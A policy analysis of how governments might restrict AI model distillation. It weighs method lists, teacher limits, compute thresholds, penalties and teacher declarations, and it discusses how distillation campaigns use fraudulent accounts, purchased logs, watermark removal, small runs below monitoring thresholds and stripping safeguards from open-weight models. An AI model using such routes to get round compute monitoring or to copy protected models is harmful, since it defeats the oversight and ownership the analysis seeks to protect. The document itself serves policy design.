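Scher and colleagues assume that the 16 H100 chips a developer may use without monitoring could run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The chips would then perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second and take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. The run above would take about 30 hours. Even at a quarter of the assumed speed, it would take five days.

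The same calculation gives mixed results for the documented campaigns. The table assumes that a 70-billion-parameter student model was trained once on all the data, and that each company's exchanges with Claude had the same average length.

| Data | Tokens | Training FLOP | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's share of the Claude exchanges | 1.4–3.6 billion | 0.6–1.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
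| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 6.4 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Moonshot's share | 31–82 billion | 1.3–3.5 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| MiniMax's share | 118–314 billion | 0.5–1.3 × 10^23 | Approval needed, or forbidden |

The threshold would therefore cover a developer that used everything from one of the largest campaigns, but not a developer that collected a few billion well-chosen tokens. Developers discard much of what they collect, which lowers the training compute. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so training it on 4 billion tokens would take 0.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half of what the 70-billion-parameter student would need.

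#### What counts as a training run

The treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Generating answers does not change any model's parameters, so using the teacher model to produce the student's training data falls outside the definition.

The compute used to generate training data, which is not counted, can be about as large as the compute used for training. Suppose a teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 20 billion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter student. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the data takes 8.0 × 10^21 FLOP, and training takes 8.4 × 10^21. Together they exceed the monitored threshold, but only the training counts toward it, so nobody has to report the run. If the teacher ran in a monitored data center, inspectors would see an existing model answering questions, which the treaty permits.

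On-policy distillation is less clear, as it was under New York's 2025 text, because the teacher model runs during training. Inspectors could argue that the teacher's computation is part of the process that optimizes the parameters.

A drafter could add "including computation used to generate or score training data" to the definition. But a developer training a student on a closed teacher's answers would not know how much computation each answer took. A simpler rule would require developers to report any run that used more than a set number of tokens written or scored by another model. A threshold low enough to cover the 4-billion-token example would also cover a lot of ordinary development.

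Lowering the FLOP threshold would also make monitoring harder. If the threshold were 10^21 FLOP, 16 H100s would reach it in less than 18 hours. To bring that time back to the original 7.3 days, the treaty would have to monitor any group of more than 1.6 chips, and Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Article II also limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A drafter should include one, because developers often train a student in several stages for ordinary reasons.

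### Code, data and traces in the student

If a training run is large enough to be inspected, inspectors may be able to detect some kinds of distillation from its code. Logit matching and on-policy distillation need a teacher model's scores, so the code has to load those scores or call the teacher. Code for fine-tuning on saved answers looks the same whether a model or a person wrote the answers, so inspectors would have to examine the data.

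The best proof would come from comparing the student model's training data with the owner's record of its own model's answers. Inspectors could compare hashes, as CNAS proposes for prompts, so neither company would have to show its files to the other. Thousands of long matching answers would be hard to explain as coincidence. Finding no matches would prove much less, because developers routinely edit and filter their data, as the Alibaba researchers did, and an owner may not keep every answer.

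Without the data, an investigator can examine only the finished model. A student may identify itself as another company's model, reuse that model's characteristic phrases, make the same odd mistakes or carry its watermark. But a model can also pick up all of these signs from AI-written text on public web pages, and their strength depends on the training method. In the experiments by Chi and colleagues, the student that reused less of GPT-5-Chat's wording got higher grades, so a student that doesn't resemble its teacher may still have learned a lot from it.

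Hidden traits like those Cloud and colleagues studied are unlikely to help detect distillation, because they generally pass only between models that share a base model, and rival companies usually train their own.

Distillation can also be indirect. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill the result. The developer of a model with some of Claude's habits may never have sent Claude a request, and may instead have distilled an intermediate model whose weights anyone could download. Finding such habits in a finished model is therefore a good reason to open an investigation, but a poor basis for a penalty.

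### Penalties in practice

The punishment for distillation has mostly been account bans. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. Since September 24, it has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, including failed distillation attempts.

Providers can ban accounts quickly and without going to court, but new accounts soon replace the banned ones. According to CNAS, one reseller lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses. Bans also cost the provider revenue. Anthropic says it gave up a meaningful amount by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that doing nothing is easier for a company because distillers are paying customers. A provider that cares less about its lead, or needs the money more, may accept that traffic.

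#### The Entity List and sanctions

By mid-October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had earlier approved adding DeepSeek, which is one of the accused companies, along with more than 100 others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A mandatory penalty like the one in S. 5252 would make such a delay harder, though the president could still grant a waiver.

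A listing might not stop distillation. The list restricts exports of controlled items, and CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat access to a model through an API as one, so an American provider might still be able to answer a listed company's requests legally. The listing would, however, make it harder for the company to buy chips and other American technology, and it would give providers a strong reason to screen the company out.

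CNAS therefore recommends sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The government would first freeze the US assets of resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued distilling, it would freeze their assets too, along with those of companies they mostly own. This sequence makes sense because resellers serve many distillers at once and the government would keep its most severe penalty in reserve.

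Distillers could also face legal action. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials could count as wire fraud or computer crime. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The service's customers were making sexual images of people without their consent, not distilling models. But the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so Microsoft needed foreign cooperation to do much more than cut off their access, and a lawsuit against distillers abroad could face the same difficulty.

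Congress is also considering restrictions on the use of distilled models. Zhou describes a provision in the Senate's defense bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them by distillation or other means. This would penalize American contractors that distill Chinese models, the reverse of what the other bills address. Procurement officers applying it would have to know which models a product was derived from. Requiring suppliers to declare their teacher models would be more practical than trying to detect them, since a false declaration to the government can itself be punished.

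#### Restrictions that need no proof

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure most likely to hurt the accused companies, a November rule on sales of AI chips to data centers in other countries. Its main requirements do not mention distillation. The Business Times reports that the rule took effect on November 19 and aims to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power overseas. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

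The Commerce Department did not have to prove that Moonshot had distilled anything, because the restriction applies whether or not a company distills. For the same reason, the rule gives a company no incentive to stop. It may even encourage distillation, because chip limits make distilled data more valuable, although they also reduce what a company can do with it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the answer to one expensive query many times.

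Outsiders have doubted from the start that Washington's response would deter anyone. After the White House memo in April, Lawfare predicted that Chinese laboratories would not be "shaking in their boots". Zhou reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has since suggested that companies' own defenses could reduce the need for government action. The delay at Z.AI gives that view some support, but those defenses protect only companies that can afford them and keep their models closed.

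### Open-weight teachers

An owner can observe use of its model only when requests reach a server that it or a partner controls. When someone distills an open-weight model on their own machines, the owner receives no prompts and has no account to ban. It may know roughly how many people downloaded the weights, but not which of them trained a student model.

The agencies' allegation that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b shows how hard distillation can be to detect. Unless Moonshot used a copy that another company hosted, no provider could have observed the distillation. The agencies would have had to learn of it from documents, informants or intelligence, or infer it from Moonshot's own models.

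A compute threshold doesn't solve this problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's larger open-weight model, GPT-oss-120b, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft treaty's limit for new models. They accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, and rely on limiting further training. But training the 70-billion-parameter student in the earlier example takes only about one three-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-oss-120b.

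A license for an open-weight model could forbid distillation or require developers to name the models they distilled from. Honest developers would comply, and a court could enforce the license against someone who admitted to distilling the model. A regulator would have to rely on whistleblowers, published papers and inspections of private computers to find other violators, just as it would to enforce a ban on distillation research.

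## Testing both rules on the same cases

A fair comparison needs a well-drafted version of each rule. Suppose the research restriction bans developing or testing any distillation method that is not on a dated list, even if the teacher and student are versions of the same model.

Suppose the act restriction has two parts. A fraud clause forbids training or selecting a model on a closed model's answers if the developer knows that someone systematically obtained them by deception. That would be enough for a government that only wanted to protect owners. A government that also wanted to uphold a compute cap would need a teacher limit:

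> No person may knowingly train or select a general-purpose model using the outputs, probabilities or judgments of another model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, even with the owner's permission.

The figure matches the draft treaty's cap for new models. The clause has no exceptions, although a real law would probably need some.

### Results for seven cases

The last column of the table assumes that both restrictions are in force.

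| Case | Does the research restriction cover it? | Would anyone notice? | Does the act restriction cover it? | Would anyone notice? | What harm remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company distills its own large model for cheap use | Only if the method is new | Rarely | Yes, under the teacher limit | Usually, because the company sells the student | Little, but users lose cheap models |
| 2. A company copies a rival's closed model | Only if the method is new | Rarely | Yes | Often, if the owner can link the accounts | The student keeps what it has already learned |
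| 3. A small group distills an open-weight model released before a compute cap | Only if the method is new | Hardly ever | Yes, under the teacher limit | Hardly ever | Nearly all of it |
| 4. A university publishes a better on-policy method tested on small models | Yes | Yes, from the paper | Only the experiments, if the teacher is above the limit | Yes, from the paper | Nobody can withdraw the method |
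| 5. A company develops such a method and keeps it secret | Yes | Rarely, without an auditor or whistleblower | Only when the company uses it with a teacher above the limit | Only if inspectors see the training run | The company benefits until the method leaks |
| 6. A model improves by self-distillation | Only if the method is new | Rarely | No | Not applicable | Whatever the model can gain without an outside teacher |
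| 7. A developer buys conversation logs from a third party | Only if the method is new | Rarely | Yes, under the teacher limit; under the fraud clause only if the buyer knows of the fraud | Rarely | Nearly all of it |

Detection is easiest when a company copies a rival's closed model, because the owner is looking for copying, and when a university publishes, because the paper is the evidence. Watermarks may also be giving investigators better evidence of copying. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. But *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) cites research showing that developers can neutralize watermarks before or after distillation.

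By the time an owner closes the accounts, the student model may already have learned a lot. CNAS warns that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distill. Fedasiuk expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, partly because DeepSeek's R1 got its efficiency mainly from a change in reinforcement learning.

Purchased conversation logs are much harder to detect. According to Lawfare, resellers of unauthorized access to American models also sell their users' requests and answers to Chinese model makers. Many of those users are students, professors and programmers asking their own questions, so the model's owner sees no sign of a distillation campaign. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls such purchases "an elusive vector". The House Homeland Security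 Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The fraud clause gives a buyer of logs a reason not to ask where they came from. A drafter could replace "knows" with "knows or should know", which would make buyers check. Logs are still less useful than direct access, because the developer cannot choose the questions or have the teacher model grade the student's attempts.

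### An old open-weight teacher

Suppose five people fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens from GPT-oss-120b. The teacher limit clearly applies, but the research restriction does not, because fine-tuning is an old method. But inspectors would not see so small a run, and nobody is likely to find out unless one of the five talks or the group releases its model.

Heavier penalties can make up for poor detection only to a point. Sen and colleagues show that some finite penalty will always deter distillation if the chance of detection rises reliably with the amount of distillation, but that penalty may have to be enormous. If the group expected to gain $1 million and had a one-in-1,000 chance of detection, only a fine above $1 billion would make distillation unprofitable on average, and the group's five members could not pay that much.

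How much this matters depends on what distillation adds, because the group already has the teacher. Anyone who wants GPT-oss-120b's abilities can run it. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards doesn't require distillation either. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing them from the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Sokhansanj wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study whether existing open-weight models provide the same boost to dangerous capabilities as distillation. If they do, a group that distills one old teacher mostly gains a cheaper model.

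A compute cap is at greater risk if the group combines several teachers or trains a new student from scratch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, so a developer could use ten times as much compute to teach a new student to match an old model's probabilities as to improve the old model directly. Inspectors would have to approve a run that large and could refuse, but the treaty has no rule about teachers for them to apply.

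While a cap is delayed, stronger teacher models also become publicly available. The House committee reports that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release.

### A secret method

Suppose a company finds a new loss function that halves the compute its student models need, and tells nobody. This breaks the research restriction. When the draft treaty's agency tests new models, it might notice that the company's students are unusually good for their compute. But if training methods normally improve threefold each year, halving the compute is worth less than eight months of progress. Better data or a stronger teacher could easily explain a difference of that size.

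The research restriction gives the company another reason to keep its method secret, because publishing it would mean admitting a violation. A regulator could offer amnesty to companies that confidentially report a new method and stop using it. Few would accept unless they thought an auditor or a departing employee might expose them anyway.

The act restriction does not cover inventing a method, but it could make the method much less valuable, because a better way to learn from a teacher is of little use to a company that cannot use a strong one. If the teacher limit applied to the company's own models, and inspectors could enforce it, the company could use its secret method only with weaker teachers or for self-distillation. For large training runs, controlling teachers may therefore limit the use of secret methods better than a ban on inventing them.

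### Self-distillation

Self-distillation usually needs outside help, such as a worked solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs none. The model attempts each problem several times. If enough attempts agree, the method treats the most common answer as the solution and trains the model on the attempts that disagreed. If five of eight attempts at a calculus problem gave 14, for example, it would train on the other three. In thinking mode, the method scored 0.7% higher than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.1% higher with an 8-billion-parameter one, even though GRPO had access to the correct answers.

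The fraud clause doesn't apply because nobody deceived anyone, and the teacher limit doesn't apply because there is no other model. A drafter could extend the limit to "another version of the same model", but it would be hard to say when a version becomes separate. Song and Zheng explain that the teacher can be a frozen copy of the student, a copy that the developer updates periodically, or a running average of the student's past parameters. An inspector would also have to read the code to find the teacher in Zhao and colleagues' method, because it produces no text.

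Extending the limit to everything a model learns from its own output would be worse. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so the rule would forbid most of the post-training that large models now receive. It would not protect anyone's property or keep capabilities from spreading to new developers. The only reason to restrict self-distillation is to stop capabilities from growing.

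The research restriction covers new forms of self-distillation, but a developer might get around it by combining old ones. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes an example. The researchers found that in ordinary self-distillation with worked solutions, the frozen teacher's guidance can become misleading as the student changes. They therefore trained one copy of a model this way and used it, without the solutions, to teach a fresh copy of the original. The resulting student was better at math and coding than both the original model and the copy that taught it. Each stage resembles a published method. A list that approved methods one at a time would allow both, so it would also have to specify which combinations count as new.

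A compute cap may be the best available limit on self-distillation, because it limits operations regardless of where the training signal comes from. On-policy self-distillation takes about 12 FLOP per parameter for each token by the formula Liu and colleagues used, or 8.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. Such a model could train on about 12 billion tokens of its own writing, or 2.4 million attempts of 5,000 tokens each, before it reached the draft treaty's monitored threshold.

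The quality of the training signal also limits what a model can gain. A majority vote is right only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. On harder problems, the method by Li and colleagues could reinforce mistakes that its agreement threshold didn't exclude.

### What each rule costs

#### Cheap deployment

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from price trends that a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. They name distillation as one of several causes but do not estimate its share. They also note that someone who can run a model at a tenth of the cost can afford to run one ten times larger, which would normally take 100 times the compute to train.

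A research restriction would preserve today's savings from distillation but prevent some future ones. The teacher limit would take effect immediately, and Google would probably have to stop distilling new versions of Gemini Flash from its largest models. The fraud clause would not raise costs for companies that distill their own models.

#### Open science

A research restriction would directly affect universities, because publishing is a large part of what they do. The teacher limit could affect them almost as much, even though its drafters had frontier models in mind. An 8-billion-parameter model passes the limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 21 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. An academic who used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a teacher would therefore break the rule.

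The teacher limit would also be easiest to enforce against the most open developers. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. A regulator could check this because Nvidia is one of the few developers that publish their post-training data, but it would be much harder to detect a violation by a company that published nothing.

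#### Safety research

A research restriction would delay safety work that needs a new training method. The teacher limit would block studies that use existing methods on strong teachers. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to conduct one such study, on whether distillation transfers a model's safeguards or removes them.

Exemptions could avoid much of this harm. The Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. In a law article, Guan also proposes broad protection for research and auditing. According to slides for the proposal, Guan would exempt such distillation only if nobody deploys the result commercially. That condition alone would not stop capabilities from spreading, because a researcher could still give away the student model's weights. A drafter could let exempt researchers publish their findings but require permission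 to release a powerful student model.

#### Competition

Sen and colleagues model a market in which one company sells a strong model and a competitor distills it. Each user has a sensitivity to quality, s, and gets a net benefit of

sq − p

from a model of quality q at price p. Suppose s is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the owner sells a model of quality 1 at a price of 0.50. Only users with s above 0.5 buy it, which is half the market.

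Now suppose the competitor distills a model of quality 0.5. It earns the most from users by charging 0.125. Users with s above 0.75 stay with the owner, and those between 0.25 and 0.75 choose the cheaper model. The share of people without any model falls from half to a quarter, and the total net benefit to users rises by 25%. The owner's revenue from users falls by half, although it also earns something from the tokens the competitor bought.

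A penalty that deterred all distillation would reverse these changes. But the model takes the quality of the owner's existing product as given, so it leaves out the owners' main argument, that copying reduces what they can earn from building the next product. The model also includes only two companies, and deterrence would harm users less if other developers could compete without distilling.

The two restrictions harm competition differently. A research restriction favors companies that already have good unpublished methods. Fedasiuk argues that stopping distillation altogether would protect two or three leading companies and harm everyone else. The teacher limit would at least apply to those companies too. The fraud clause would do the least harm, because competitors could still use open-weight models and openly buy answers from model owners willing to sell them.

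Sen and colleagues also identify a drawback of stopping owners from distilling their own models. An owner that cannot reliably detect copying can distill a cheaper version of its own model and compete with the copier on price. If making that version is inexpensive enough, this can make copying unprofitable while still giving users a choice. A strict teacher limit would remove this defense.

### Combining the rules

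#### A frozen technique list and control of access

A government could forbid methods that are not on a fixed list and require owners to control who uses the strongest closed models. Inspectors would check large training runs for unlisted methods, which would reduce the value of secret research. Identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts would make it harder to copy a closed model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that large-scale distillation also takes substantial compute, so export controls on chips would help.

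Access controls strict enough to stop nearly all copying also stop ordinary use. According to Lawfare, the export controls briefly imposed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. Looser controls would leave a market for resold access and conversation logs.

This combination would not affect small groups that use open-weight teachers. It would also let the owners of closed models decide who may distill those models, and the owners would have a commercial reason to refuse competitors. The government could limit that power by requiring owners to give a reason for each refusal and letting customers appeal.

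The technique list would also become outdated. Some new methods will make student models safer without making them more capable, and a fixed list would exclude those too.

#### Licenses for distilling one's own models

A license could make the teacher limit tolerable for companies that distill their own models. The regulator could require a company to disclose its training code, test the student for dangerous abilities and show that the student kept the teacher's safeguards. The company could then sell cheap models, and the regulator might notice a secret method when the company used it.

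Governments might need licenses too. The Center for Data Innovation says the US government's distillation of models it has lawfully bought or licensed is completely different from fraudulent copying, and it asks Congress to write that distinction into law.

The main drawback is that licenses would favor companies that already own a strong teacher model. A company without one would have to train it from scratch, which a compute cap might forbid. Guan proposes a short period of compulsory licensing, with a levy, for direct commercial cloning of protected weights. If a government applied the same idea to distillation, a new company could pay to distill an established company's model. This would help competition but also spread capabilities, so it would suit a government concerned with fair payment, but not one that wanted to keep those capabilities from rivals.

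#### Limits on releasing weights

If developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, small groups would eventually have to choose between older teachers and closed ones whose owners could observe how they were used. This would limit future teachers but not existing ones. It would also take away the models that many academics and small companies build on. Interconnects estimates that American replacements for Chinese open-weight models would take at least six months to build and catch on.

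A limit in one country would mostly change where the teacher models come from. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy with state support, so American developers would probably distill more Chinese models, as Nvidia already does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that restrictions on open weights, without other measures, push demand toward systems that are harder to observe and govern. An agreement that included the United States and China would avoid part of this problem, but only if both enforced it.

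#### Declaring the teacher and counting its compute

A duty to declare the teacher model would help when investigators can see a student model but cannot tell where it came from. The draft treaty requires a report before a large training run but doesn't specifically require it to list the models that generated or scored the data, so a drafter could add that requirement.

Counting all of a teacher's compute toward its student would have almost the same effect as the teacher limit. Any student of GPT-oss-120b would start at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the cap. If the rule counted only 1%, the same student would start at 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It would need approval but could stay below the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. A student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would start at 10^24 FLOP, already above that limit. The 1% figure is arbitrary, and the regulator would need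 confidential figures for closed models, because their owners rarely publish how much compute they used.

The teacher model can also be hard to identify. Interconnects gives an example in which a developer uses a GPT model's output to train a small model that converts PDFs to text, then uses the small model to produce training data for a third model. It is unclear whether the third model is distilled from GPT. If developers had to declare every model that contributed even indirectly to their training data, the list could be very long for almost any model trained on recent web pages.

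A workable rule could require developers to declare only the models whose output they deliberately generated, collected or bought, and to pass that declaration on to anyone who trains on their own model's output. With the 1% count, a teacher's contribution would fall by a factor of 100 at each step, so it would soon become negligible. People who sell conversation logs would have to name the model that produced them, and buyers could no longer benefit from not asking which model it was.

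Relying on declarations gives dishonest developers an advantage unless someone checks the declarations. The House committee warns that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A regulator could punish false declarations, but it would first have to find them using the same imperfect evidence it now uses to detect distillation.

The duty would also have to apply to small training runs, since many useful student models fall below the treaty's reporting threshold. Requiring a declaration whenever someone releases or sells a general-purpose model would cover most of the students that reach other people. A group that distilled an old open-weight model and kept the student to itself would still not have to declare it.
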